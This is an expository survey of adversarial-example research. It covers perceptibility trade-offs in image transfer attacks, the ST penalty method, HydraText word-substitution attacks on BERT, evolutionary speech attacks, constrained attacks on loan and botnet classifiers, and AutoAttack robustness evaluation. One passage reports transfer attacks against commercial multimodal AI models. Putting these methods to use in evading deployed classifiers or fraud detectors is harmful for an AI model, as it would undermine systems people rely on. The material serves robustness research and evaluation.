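MI-FGSM needed a budget of 22/255 to succeed about half the time, whereas MDCSMEF needed only 6/255. MDCSMEF combines MEF, the search for flat maxima, with a rule that takes smaller steps for pixel values where the gradient has been strong. A perturbation of 6/255 can still be visible, since people identified most altered images at 4/255 in the largest human test described in the previous section.

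Zhao and colleagues' own data support this reply. They repeated their experiment at 8/255, so one can compare stronger attacks at half the budget with PGD at the full budget.

| Attack and budget | Success on unseen models | PSNR | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 16/255 | 54.3% | 28.1 | 0.175 | 33.8 |
| TI (shifted copies of the image), 8/255 | 57.8% | 33.3 | 0.063 | 29.3 |
| DI, 8/255 | 62.8% | 33.4 | 0.062 | 35.8 |
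| FIA, 8/255 | 63.1% | 31.9 | 0.086 | 85.8 |
| GAPF, 8/255 | 65.6% | 30.8 | 0.095 | 146.5 |

Eight of the 23 attacks have a higher mean success rate at 8/255 than PGD has at 16/255. All eight also have a better PSNR, SSIM, colour difference and LPIPS. Only TI has a better FID as well, so on these averages TI at half the budget dominates PGD. TI's success rate is higher than PGD's on two of the four models and about two percentage points lower on the other two. FIA and GAPF have higher success rates than PGD on all four.

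### How many of seven attacks are worth considering?

How large the trade-off appears depends strongly on the metric. These are seven attacks that Dai and colleagues tested at 16/255, with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Lower values are better for all three metrics.

| Attack | Success | LPIPS | NIQE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0% | 0.155 | 8.29 | 40.9 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.9% | 0.289 | 13.08 | 59.9 |
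| MDCSMI | 46.7% | 0.343 | 23.74 | 73.3 |
| DIM | 57.1% | 0.296 | 10.34 | 76.4 |
| GRA | 74.7% | 0.262 | 7.88 | 97.5 |
| MDCSMEF | 81.2% | 0.214 | 7.08 | 112.3 |
| OPS | 96.1% | 0.293 | 6.75 | 143.2 |

If the goals are a high success rate and a low LPIPS, MDCSMEF dominates MI-FGSM, MDCSMI, DIM and GRA at this budget, because it succeeds more often than each of them and has a lower LPIPS. Of the three remaining attacks, PGD has the lowest LPIPS, OPS has the highest success rate, and MDCSMEF is a compromise between them.

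If FID replaces LPIPS, none of the seven attacks dominates another, because each gain in success comes with a higher FID. With NIQE there is no trade-off, because OPS has both the highest success rate and the best NIQE. Of the six other metrics Dai and colleagues used, four leave the same three attacks undominated as LPIPS does, while DISTS and TOPIQ leave five.

FID may exaggerate the conflict because it compares features from an Inception network, and Inception-v3 is one of the models attacked in both studies. A perturbation that fools this network has to change its internal features, so the way FID is calculated probably creates some link between it and attack success. The generator attacks are at a further disadvantage on FID because they add much the same pattern to every image, which shifts the features of the whole set in one direction.

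### Raising the budget and changing the method

"Trade-off" can mean that a given attack succeeds more often when it makes larger changes, and there is good evidence for this. It can also mean that a better attack must be more visible than a worse one, which the results in the tables above contradict, at least as far as the metrics go.

Halving the budget lowered the mean success rate of PGD and all 23 other attacks in Zhao and colleagues' tests. PGD's success rate fell from 54.3% to 36.3%, while its LPIPS improved from 0.175 to 0.058. Newer models show the same pattern. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested an attack on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, three commercial models that accept images. The attack's average success rate over 100 image pairs rose from 4.0% at a budget of 4/255 to 28.3% at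 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255.

A larger perturbation budget does not always improve transfer. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of medical-image classifiers, raised the budget from 2/255 to 32/255 with hardly any effect on attack success. Black-box success stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% on convolutional networks and between 91.4% and 92.8% on vision transformers. White-box attacks on the transformers had little room to improve because they succeeded at least 99.5% of the time at every budget, but that does not explain why transfer to the convolutional networks stayed below 80%. Whatever the cause, an attacker in this setting has little reason to use more than 2/255.

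A larger perturbation budget cannot reduce the success rate of an ideal attack, so some trade-off remains unless a tiny perturbation already fools every model. But nobody knows the highest possible transfer rate at each budget, and the tested attacks differ so much that comparing two of them is little help in estimating it.

### ST: penalising the largest change

Dai and colleagues try to improve the trade-off by modifying existing attacks. Their method, ST, keeps an attack's way of choosing a direction but changes how the perturbation moves in that direction.

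Dai and colleagues address saturation, where many pixel values change by the full amount allowed. The standard settings encourage this because ten steps of 1.6/255 add up to exactly 16/255, so any value that moves in the same direction at every step finishes at the limit. They say saturated values cause the coloured speckle and the rings along edges that make strong attacks visible.

ST adds a penalty on the largest change to the usual objective:

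minimise −J(x + δ) + λ · ‖δ‖∞, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

J is the classification loss, which the attacker wants to raise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. ST uses both a weighted sum and a cap.

The penalty is awkward to handle directly. When one value is the largest, the slope of ‖δ‖∞ involves only that value, out of 150,528. Combining the penalty and the cap in a single exact step also has no simple formula. Dai and colleagues get around this by rewriting the penalty in what is called its dual form:

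λ · ‖δ‖∞ = the largest possible value of Σ δᵢzᵢ, over all z with ‖z‖₁ ≤ λ

If δ = (0.03, −0.02, 0.01) and λ = 2, the best z puts all its weight on the largest change. This z = (2, 0, 0) gives 2 × 0.03 = 0.06, which equals λ · ‖δ‖∞. Splitting the weight as z = (1, −1, 0) gives only 0.05.

ST keeps a running version of z, called v, which pushes back against large changes. Both δ and v start at zero, and each step works as follows:

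1. The original attack computes its direction u, for example from momentum or from transformed copies of the image.
2. ST adds α(u − v) to δ, then projects the result back to the permitted range. This is the same clipping as in PGD.
3. ST adds β(2δ_new − δ_old) to v, which looks one step ahead along the latest movement of δ. If the absolute values in v now add up to more than λ, ST projects v back to that limit.

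The projection in step 3 subtracts the same amount from the absolute value of every entry, stopping at zero. For example, with a limit of 1, the vector (0.9, 0.6, 0.1) becomes (0.65, 0.35, 0). The push-back therefore concentrates on the pixel values that have changed most.

For example, suppose there are two pixel values, the budget is 4 units, and the attack's direction is (2, 0.5) at every step. Let α = β = 1 and λ = 1.5.

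| Step | δ without ST | δ with ST | v after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) | (1.5, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 1.0) | (2.5, 1.0) | (1.5, 0) |
| 3 | (4, 1.5) | (3.0, 1.5) | (1.5, 0) |
| 4 | (4, 2.0) | (3.5, 2.0) | (1.5, 0) |
| 5 | (4, 2.5) | (4.0, 2.5) | (1.5, 0) |

ST delays the first value from reaching the limit until step 5 instead of step 2, and doesn't change how the second value moves. A real attack lasts ten steps and its directions vary, so ST may keep some values from reaching the limit at all.

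This also suggests how ST can make images look better without lowering the maximum change. In most of Dai and colleagues' experiments, the largest change was exactly ε with or without ST. The perturbations (0.03, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03) and (0.03, 0.01, 0.02, 0.01) have the same l∞ norm, but their l2 norms are 0.060 and 0.039. Dai and colleagues think ST similarly leaves fewer values at the limit, but they offer this as a plausible explanation, not a measured result.

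ST's update rule may also contribute. The attacks that ST modifies usually end each step by taking the sign of u, which moves every pixel value by the same amount. ST's published update uses u itself, so values with weak gradients move less. The penalty evidently matters too, because strengthening it from low to moderate substantially improved the image-quality scores.

ST is not guaranteed to find the best perturbation. The convergence proof for its family of methods requires −J to be convex, which does not hold for neural networks. The proof also requires αβ to be below 1, but the default settings give 1.004. Dai and colleagues justify this setting with a simplified model that stays stable for αβ up to 4/3, and with experiments in which values of β from 60 to 260 all worked.

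### What ST gains

Dai and colleagues applied ST at 16/255 to all seven attacks in the earlier table. On average, LPIPS fell by 17.1%, NIQE by 13.7% and FID by 2.5%. The average success rate rose by about half a percentage point, or 1.0% in relative terms. Only OPS became less successful, falling from 96.1% to 95.7%, and the only image-quality score that got worse was PGD's FID, which rose slightly.

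Adding ST helped MI-FGSM the most, lowering its LPIPS from 0.289 to 0.198. For MDCSMEF, LPIPS fell only from 0.214 to 0.199. Choosing a better attack helps at least as much as adding ST. Switching from MI-FGSM to MDCSMEF, without ST, lowers LPIPS from 0.289 to 0.214 and nearly doubles the success rate. It also lowers the budget needed for 50% success from 22/255 to 6/255, while adding ST to MI-FGSM lowers it only to 20/255. Adding ST to MDCSMEF leaves the budget at 6/255, though the images may still look better.

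An attacker could also make a perturbation less visible by lowering ε, so ST is useful only if it does better than that. Dai and colleagues compared the two options for MI-FGSM by varying the penalty strength at a fixed budget of 16/255 and, separately, lowering the original attack's budget from 16/255 to 2/255. At similar image quality, the version with ST succeeded more often. Moderate penalties improved image quality while success stayed roughly constant, but very strong ones made both the perturbation and the success rate collapse.

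The type of penalty also mattered. With MI-FGSM, penalising the l∞ norm gave the lowest LPIPS, 0.198, compared with 0.258 for l2 and 0.241 for l1. Dai and colleagues write that the l∞ version had the highest success rate, but their table lists 44.2% for l∞ and 44.6% for l2. The l1 penalty had the best NIQE, 7.68 compared with 10.36 for l∞, so the best choice of penalty again depends partly on the metric.

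Dai and colleagues also compared ST with three transfer attacks designed to be hard to see, this time with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate. PS Attack limits the change to each pixel according to what the eye can perceive. CAME uses maps of the regions that influence several classifiers' predictions, and TESSER smooths the perturbation. The table compares them at budgets where each attack succeeded about 63% of the time.

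| Attack at about 63% success | LPIPS | NIQE |
|---|---|---|
| PS Attack | 0.320 | 8.23 |
| CAME | 0.156 | 6.40 |
| TESSER | 0.162 | 5.32 |
| MDCSMEF with ST | 0.113 | 5.28 |
| OPS with ST | 0.042 | 4.83 |

OPS with ST has about a quarter of the LPIPS of CAME, the specialised attack closest to it on that metric. Most of this lead probably comes from OPS, because on this surrogate ST lowered LPIPS by an average of only 7.1% at 16/255, across the three attacks that Dai and colleagues tested with and without it. An attack designed purely for transfer thus appears to beat attacks designed for stealth, once it can use a smaller perturbation budget.

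### How far to trust these comparisons

Dai and colleagues average their success rates over eight models, one of which is the surrogate. Attacks almost always fool the surrogate, so including it raises the averages of weak attacks most. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues covers the same eight models and shows how large this effect is.

| Attack | Average with the surrogate | Average on the seven unseen models |
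|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 29.6% | 19.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 42.5% | 34.3% |
| DIM | 56.9% | 50.9% |
| GRA | 74.9% | 71.7% |
| OPS | 96.9% | 96.5% |

The order stays the same, and including the surrogate in the average does not explain why stronger attacks beat PGD at matched success. If PGD fools the surrogate nearly every time, its average of 32% corresponds to about 22% on the unseen models. A stronger attack with the same average can't fool the surrogate more than 100% of the time, so it must do about as well or better on the unseen models. But none of the seven unseen models has a defence, so the result may not carry over to defended models.

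The gains from ST itself are less certain, because Dai and colleagues tuned its penalty strength on the same 1,000 images they used for the final results. They chose the value that gave the best image-quality scores for each attack, from 0.25 for PGD to 3.9 for OPS. Tuning on the test images probably makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would be on new images. The ViT-B/16 experiment gives a rough check, because it reused the settings chosen for ResNet-50. For the same three attacks, the average reduction in LPIPS was 12.2% on ResNet-50 and 7.1% on ViT-B/16.

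Matching attacks by success rate also ignores differences in computation. All the attacks ran for ten steps, but some compute many more gradients per step than others. Zhao and colleagues compared DI with VT, the neighbourhood-sampling idea behind VMI-FGSM, using an Inception-v3 surrogate and a ResNet-50 victim. VT with 20 copies of the image per step succeeded 68.6% of the time and DI with one copy 65.4%, but DI with 20 copies reached 76.5%. In the tests on commercial AI models, increasing the number of steps from 50 to 300 at the same perturbation budget raised average success from 29.0% to 60.0%. Some of the apparent gains in transfer without added visibility may therefore come from extra computation.

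Dai and colleagues did not ask people to judge any images, which is the largest gap. They acknowledge this and rely on metrics, but even the best metrics correlated poorly with people's ratings in SCOOTER, the human study described in the previous section. Zhao and colleagues did ask people, but only about images made at the same budget. Neither study shows whether people find a strong attack at a small budget harder to notice than a weak attack at a large one.

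### What human ratings say about transfer

SCOOTER offers some indirect evidence. Fazlija and colleagues took the altered images that people had rated and tested them on four more classifiers, an ordinary ResNet-50 and three transformers. They calculated the rank correlation between each image's average rating and the number of these classifiers it fooled. A positive correlation means that less noticeable images tended to fool more classifiers.

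| Attack | Rank correlation | 95% interval | Rated images that fooled none of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 0.060 | −0.039 to 0.155 | 92.4% |
| cAdv | 0.076 | 0.008 to 0.144 | 63.9% |
| NCF | −0.026 | −0.070 to 0.021 | 60.7% |
| DiffAttack | −0.159 | −0.213 to −0.102 | 42.4% |
| AdvPP | −0.059 | −0.178 to 0.066 | 75.9% |
| ACA | −0.069 | −0.127 to −0.008 | 17.0% |

The interval includes zero for three attacks. DiffAttack and ACA show a weak form of the expected trade-off, and cAdv shows a slight tendency in the other direction. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that fooling several models and fooling people are largely separate goals.

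That conclusion is a little too strong. Most images from DiffAttack, NCF and ACA had only about two ratings each, and such noisy averages push any correlation towards zero. Nearly all the SemanticAdv images fooled none of the extra classifiers, which leaves little variation to explain. The true relationships could be stronger than those in the table, particularly for DiffAttack. The correlations also compare different images altered by the same attack at one setting, so they don't show what would happen if the attacker changed the budget or switched attacks.

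GA-DMI-FSA, the transfer attack in SCOOTER's seventh study, crafts each image on several models and uses other models to find the smallest perturbation budget at which the attack succeeds. People rated its images −0.52 on average, the same as those from AdvPP, the least visible of the six main attacks. Designing for transfer did not make the perturbations unusually visible, but very few of the images fooled the hardened classifier.

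Among the six main attacks, the one that transferred best was again far from the easiest to see. On average, the four extra classifiers mislabelled 68% of ACA's images, 36% of DiffAttack's and less than 20% of those from each of the other attacks. ACA also had the second-smallest gap between people's ratings of real and altered images, so by these two measures it dominates every attack except AdvPP. However, Fazlija and colleagues describe its results as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals, often with the main object in an abstract form. If a person can no longer tell what the object is, it is hardly a mistake for a classifier to label it differently.

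## Which goals are traded off for text, speech and tabular data?

Pixel norms work for images because a small change to any pixel leaves a valid image that looks much the same. In a film review, by contrast, replacing "film" with "movie" and replacing "good" with "bad" both change one word, but only the second reverses the verdict. Delaying a speech recording by a millisecond changes almost every number in the file, yet it sounds the same. In a bank's table, changing one column can make a row invalid, for example if a total no longer equals the sum of its parts. Attackers therefore need a different measure of closeness for each kind of data, and for tables they also have to keep the input valid.

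### Text: replace few words and keep the meaning

Most attacks on text classifiers replace words with substitutes from a prepared list, such as a list of synonyms. Words are discrete, so an attacker cannot change them by a small step along a gradient, as they can with pixel values. Dong and colleagues give this as a reason to use evolutionary search.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, present HydraText, a black-box attack with three goals:

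- lower the probability of the true class until the label changes, after which all successes count as equal;
- replace as few words as possible;
- keep the sentence's meaning, measured by the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two texts from a language network.

The third goal only breaks ties between candidates that are equal on the first two. HydraText starts from the original text. At each step, it picks a random member of its population and makes three children: one replaces an additional word, one restores a replaced word, and one swaps a substitute for a different one. A child enters the population unless an existing member dominates it. A child that enters removes any members it matches or beats on the first two goals.

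Suppose HydraText's population contains the original review, a version with one replaced word and a true-class probability of 0.80, a version with two replaced words and a probability of 0.62, and a version with three replaced words that is misclassified. If a child of the one-word version succeeds with two replacements, it removes both the two-word and the three-word versions. The population never holds more than one success, so HydraText, like SA-MOO, returns a single example rather than a choice of trade-offs. Unlike SA-MOO, it keeps failed versions with fewer replacements than the current success, which can lead to a success that also needs fewer replacements.

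Liu and colleagues tested HydraText on five datasets with three classifiers each. The results here are for attacks on BERT, a 2018 language model, using short movie reviews and news items. TextFooler replaces the most influential words first, and PSO moves a population of candidates towards the best ones found.

| Text | Attack | Success | Words replaced | Similarity | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
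| Film reviews | TextFooler | 78.6% | 14.7% | 0.597 | 128 |
| Film reviews | PSO | 84.6% | 11.2% | 0.615 | 502 |
| Film reviews | HydraText | 86.1% | 10.8% | 0.702 | 272 |
| News | TextFooler | 57.5% | 12.9% | 0.647 | 338 |
| News | PSO | 66.4% | 13.6% | 0.605 | 5,126 |
| News | HydraText | 75.0% | 11.7% | 0.676 | 1,357 |

PSO is the fairest comparison because it uses the same kind of substitutes as HydraText, and HydraText dominates it on all four measures in both tests. HydraText had the highest similarity in all 15 dataset-classifier pairings and the highest success rate in nine, counting one tie.

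The version of HydraText that uses only the predicted label succeeded on 96.3% of the news items, more than the version that uses probabilities. The two versions had different substitute lists, so the choice of list may matter more than access to probabilities.

HydraText optimises similarity directly, which partly explains why similarity is high. The human test is more independent. Five volunteers judged 400 altered film reviews, and an example counted as valid if most volunteers still gave it the original review's label.

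| Attack | Valid examples | Naturalness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GADe (sees only labels) | 63.0% | 2.96 |
| PSO | 66.7% | 3.18 |
| HydraText | 77.8% | 3.59 |

If these shares hold for the whole set of film reviews, HydraText produces valid adversarial examples for about 67% of them and PSO for about 56%. One review calls a film "as saccharine as it is disposable". Both methods fooled BERT by changing the last word. HydraText changed it to "expendable", which keeps the insult, while PSO changed it to "convenient", which does not.

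Liu and colleagues report that an earlier multi-objective text attack, from 2020, did clearly worse than single-objective ones. All the classifiers in these tests predate today's large language models, so the success rates may not carry over to those models.

### Speech: wrong words in a familiar sound

A speech recogniser returns a sentence, so an attack can succeed to different degrees. *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems using Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization* (Khare, Aralikatte and Mani, 2018) measures success by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. An untargeted attack aims for a transcript far from the original, while a targeted attack aims for one close to a chosen phrase.

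Their second goal is acoustic similarity. For each 25-millisecond window, they compute mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a short description of the sound's spectrum that spaces frequencies roughly as the ear does. They try to keep these coefficients close to the original recording's.

A two-second clip has 32,000 values. The search starts with 100 noisy copies of the clip. For up to 50 generations, it averages pairs of copies in different proportions and adds random noise to a few values. Khare and colleagues tried NSGA-II and a simpler genetic algorithm on 100 clips and two speech recognisers. The table shows the NSGA-II results. Khare and colleagues call the figures word error rates, but the figures appear to be average numbers of wrong words per clip.

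| Recogniser | Clean clips | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack, compared with the chosen phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech | 0.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Kaldi | 1.0 | 4.7 | 3.3 |

The simpler algorithm did better in the untargeted attack on DeepSpeech, with 5.4 wrong words. In one clip, "the one you are blocking" became "the money of locking". The chosen phrases started about five or six words away from the original transcripts, so the targeted attack removed most of the difference on DeepSpeech but less on Kaldi. A rival attack that also used the recogniser's internal scores still had 5.0 wrong words on the same task, which is hardly any progress, so it may not have run for long enough.

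The altered clips had a correlation of 0.97 or 0.98 with the originals. If the correlation was calculated from the waveforms, even 0.98 allows unrelated noise with about 4% of the speech's power. Noise at that level, 14 decibels below the speech, is normally audible.

The listening test was more favourable. When 27 people tried to tell original clips from altered ones, they were right half the time, no better than guessing. Asked about altered clips, 73% said they sounded natural and 27% heard ticks in the background. The listeners' transcripts of altered clips had 1.5 wrong words on average. Without a figure for clean clips, it is unclear how many of these errors the attack caused.

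Clips made to fool Kaldi also caused 3.6 errors on DeepSpeech, almost as many as clips made with NSGA-II to fool DeepSpeech itself did. The attacks could have transferred, or DeepSpeech may just be sensitive to noise. Testing random noise of the same loudness would help distinguish these explanations.

An attacker who plays a perturbation over someone else's speech must also allow for timing errors, because the perturbation may start slightly early or late. Ishida and Ono (2020), in *Adjust-free adversarial example generation in speech recognition using evolutionary multi-objective optimization*, evolved perturbations that still work when the timing is off. The overview *Adversarial Attacks on ASR Systems* (2022) describes evolutionary attacks on speech as strong but requiring many queries. Like the text results, these are for older models, and current recognisers may respond differently.

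### Tables: a loan that cannot exist

Suppose someone applies to borrow $10,000 for 36 months at 1% interest a month. The amount L, the monthly rate R and the number of months T determine the monthly instalment I:

I = L · R · (1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1)

This gives $332.14. Suppose an invented classifier rejects any application with a risk score of 0.5 or more, and an attacker considers two changes. To measure distance, we divide amounts by 40,000 and instalments by 1,500 to put them on similar scales, then take the l2 norm.

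| Application | Amount | Instalment | Risk score | Distance | Error in the instalment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $10,000 | $332.14 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 |
| U | $10,000 | $290.00 | 0.45 | 0.028 | $42.14 |
| V | $9,000 | $298.93 | 0.47 | 0.033 | 0 |

U dominates V on risk score and distance alone. But U is not a valid application, because $290 a month does not repay $10,000 on these terms. Correcting the instalment turns U back into the original application, which the classifier rejects. V is valid, and the classifier accepts it.

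In real tables, some columns are outside the attacker's control, some allow only certain values, and some depend on others. A categorical feature usually takes up several columns, one per category, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the rest. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), HopSkipJump, an attack designed for images, put values as high as 247,739 in such columns. A version that enforced the table's rules kept the values valid and took little extra time.

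### MoEvA2: validity as a third goal

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2021) turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the rule holds. For an equation, the penalty is the difference between the two sides. For a rule that a must not exceed b, it is the larger of a − b and zero. The paper's evolutionary attack, MoEvA2, minimises the probability of the class the attacker wants to avoid, the l2 distance and the sum of the penalties. With the penalty as a third goal, U no longer dominates V. An attack counts as successful only if the label changes, the distance is within the budget and every penalty is zero.

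MoEvA2 uses a variant of NSGA-III. It starts from copies of the original row, which already obeys all the rules. This worked better than starting from random points. Mutation never changes a fixed column or moves a value out of its range.

The comparison included C-PGD, a version of PGD that subtracts the penalties from the loss and repairs some columns after each step. The table shows results for neural networks on loan applications and on network traffic from botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers.

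| Data | Attack | Valid | Fools the classifier | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | PGD | 0% | 22.2% | 0% |
| Loans | PGD, then a solver enforces the rules | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Loans | C-PGD | 61.7% | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Loans | MoEvA2 | 100% | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| Botnets | PGD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Botnets | PGD, then a solver enforces the rules | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Botnets | C-PGD | 0% | 17.6% | 0% |
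| Botnets | MoEvA2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

As with the corrected application U, enforcing the rules with the solver undid the attack. C-PGD often either fooled the model or followed the rules, but it rarely did both. The botnet data have 360 rules linking columns, and Simonetto and colleagues think the gradients of so many penalties conflict. MoEvA2 needed 1,000 generations on these data, and with 100 it succeeded only 12.9% of the time.

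MoEvA2 also works on random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees and have no usable gradient. Its success rate on four datasets ranged from 5.4% to 41.5%.

### A better gradient attack closes most of the gap

Three years later, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) argued in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* that C-PGD had failed partly because of its design. Their new version, CAPGD, uses momentum and, like APGD, adapts its step size. After every step, it recalculates columns that are calculated from others, such as the instalment. It runs once from the original row and once from a random point nearby.

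A combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and uses MoEvA2 only on the rows where CAPGD fails. The table shows the share of rows that the networks still classify correctly, averaged from the published results for five network designs. A lower share is better for the attacker. Invalid examples count as failed attacks.

| Data | No attack | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA | Seconds: CAPGD / MoEvA2 / CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
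| Phishing addresses | 93.4% | 34.3% | 34.8% | 27.6% | 3 / 95 / 44 |
| Loans | 67.7% | 18.3% | 18.4% | 12.9% | 3 / 70 / 37 |
| Intensive-care survival | 76.5% | 47.3% | 53.8% | 45.2% | 3 / 61 / 45 |
| Botnets | 95.9% | 95.9% | 65.1% | 65.1% | 6 / 113 / 128 |

On the first three datasets, the gradient attack, CAPGD, does as well on average as the evolutionary search, MoEvA2, or better, and takes at most about a twentieth of the time. Results on individual networks vary widely. Against one loan network, CAPGD left 2.6% of rows correctly classified and MoEvA2 left 24.1%, while against another CAPGD left 27.1% and MoEvA2 left 10.7%. Combining the attacks works better than using either alone because they often succeed on different rows.

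On the botnet data, CAPGD never succeeded. MoEvA2 fooled one network on every row and another on more than half, but barely affected the other three. With 1,000 generations instead of 100, it also fooled one of those three on every row.

*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) then used CAA to test more than 200 models on five datasets. For models without adversarial training, resistance to attacks that ignore the rules did not predict resistance to attacks that obey them. The fifth dataset describes malware in 24,222 columns, and CAA hardly affected any of the networks trained on it. Simonetto and colleagues call these networks completely robust, but a search of 100 generations may be too short for so many columns.

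### Validity in 2025 and 2026

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applies MoEvA2 and CAPGD to large pretrained models for tables, and calls MoEvA2 the state of the art among search-based attacks that respect such rules.

Gradient attacks have also continued to improve. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) attacks first and then uses a solver to enforce the rules, an approach that had failed completely in 2021. Its gradient attack respects column types from the start and breaks fewer of the rules between columns, so the solver has less to correct. The solver also tries to keep the row misclassified. CaFA produced valid, misclassified rows more often than earlier attacks, with small changes to few columns.

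CaFA also learns the rules between columns from the data, so nobody has to write them by hand. A missing rule lets invalid examples through, while a false one excludes attacks that would work. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 53 studies and found that 28 considered relations between columns, but only 13 covered these relations, fixed columns and permitted values together. *TabAttackBench* (2025) takes its attacks from image research, including FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

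Distance is harder to interpret for tables than for text or speech. Simonetto and colleagues use the l2 norm because it is well established, and note that nobody has checked the proposed alternatives against human judgement. Ben-Tov and colleagues use distance mainly to represent the money or effort an attacker may need to change each column.

### Where multi-objective search helped

Multi-objective search is most clearly justified for tabular data when there are many rules or the classifier has no gradients. On the botnet data, MoEvA2 found valid attacks where both C-PGD and CAPGD found none. When there are fewer rules, CAPGD is a better first choice, and MoEvA2 can then be run on the rows where CAPGD fails.

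For text, HydraText consistently outperforms PSO, and human evaluators confirmed part of this advantage. But Liu and colleagues think its high success rate comes from its ability to restore and swap words, which most of its rivals lacked. The extra goals more plausibly explain why it replaces fewer words and preserves more of the meaning. They did not test a gradient attack, so it is unclear whether one would do as well. The evidence is weakest for speech, where the test used 100 clips and the only rival made almost no progress.

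All three comparisons are between complete attacks. Measuring the effect of keeping the goals separate would require running the same search twice, once with separate goals and once with the goals added into a single score.

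## How do these attacks measure a classifier's robustness?

A classifier's robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly under every permitted perturbation. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) points out that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Researchers instead run an attack and measure the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly. A successful attack proves that the classifier fails on that input, but where an attack fails, a stronger one might still succeed. The result is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

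Certification methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, for some inputs, that no perturbation within the budget can change the label. This bound is usually far too low, but for one classifier of handwritten digits it nearly meets the upper bound from attacks. The classifier's makers reported a robust accuracy of 96.38% at an l∞ budget of 0.3. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) lowered this to 93.96% with a stronger attack, close to the certified lower bound of 93.32%. Most classifiers have no useful lower bound, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the strength of the attack.

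### How a strong-looking attack can fail

An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. The network in the first section gives a picture of a cat the logits 2, 1 and 0. If its maker multiplies every logit by 200, no image's label changes, but the probability of "dog" for this picture falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and the probability of "cat" rounds to 1. The computed gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

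Croce and Hein tested a defended CIFAR-10 network that classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was still 79.67% under a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss, but other attacks reduced it to 40.22%. Plain PGD on the cross-entropy loss also became much more effective when Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant.

They propose a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

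DLR = −( true class's logit − highest other logit ) / ( highest logit − third-highest logit )

For the logits 2, 1 and 0, DLR is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. For 400, 200 and 0, it is also −200/400 = −0.5. While the predicted label is correct, DLR lies between −1 and 0, and the attacker tries to push it above zero.

A fixed step size is another weakness of PGD. APGD starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since the last check. It then resumes from the best image found so far. With cross-entropy loss, replacing the best version of PGD with APGD lowered the average measured robust accuracy of 43 defended models from 54.84% to 54.00%. Switching APGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered it to 48.53%, so changing the loss had a larger effect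 than adapting the step size.

### AutoAttack: four attacks, and the worst result for each image

AutoAttack combines four attacks whose weaknesses differ:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss;
- APGD on a targeted version of DLR, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores;
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack, aimed at the same nine classes;
- Square Attack, which uses 5,000 queries and no gradients.

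Each gradient attack takes 100 steps per run. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, and running them all takes 1,900 gradient steps plus the queries. The settings are the same for every model, so they need no tuning.

The table shows why one attack is not enough. For four CIFAR-10 defences, it compares the robust accuracy their developers reported with the accuracy Croce and Hein measured in 2020, at a budget of about 8/255. Each row is labelled with the developers' names.

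| Defence | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Pang | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Wang and Zhang | 58.6% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Xiao | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The three gradient attacks give nearly the same robust accuracy on the adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues. On Pang's network, the cross-entropy attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 89%, when the true figure is zero. On Wang and Zhang's network, combining the attacks lowers the measured robust accuracy by almost two percentage points more than the best single attack does, because different attacks succeed on different images.

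Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 defended models without random components and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of them. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, the original evaluation used 180 restarts of 200 steps each, and AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the reported figure.

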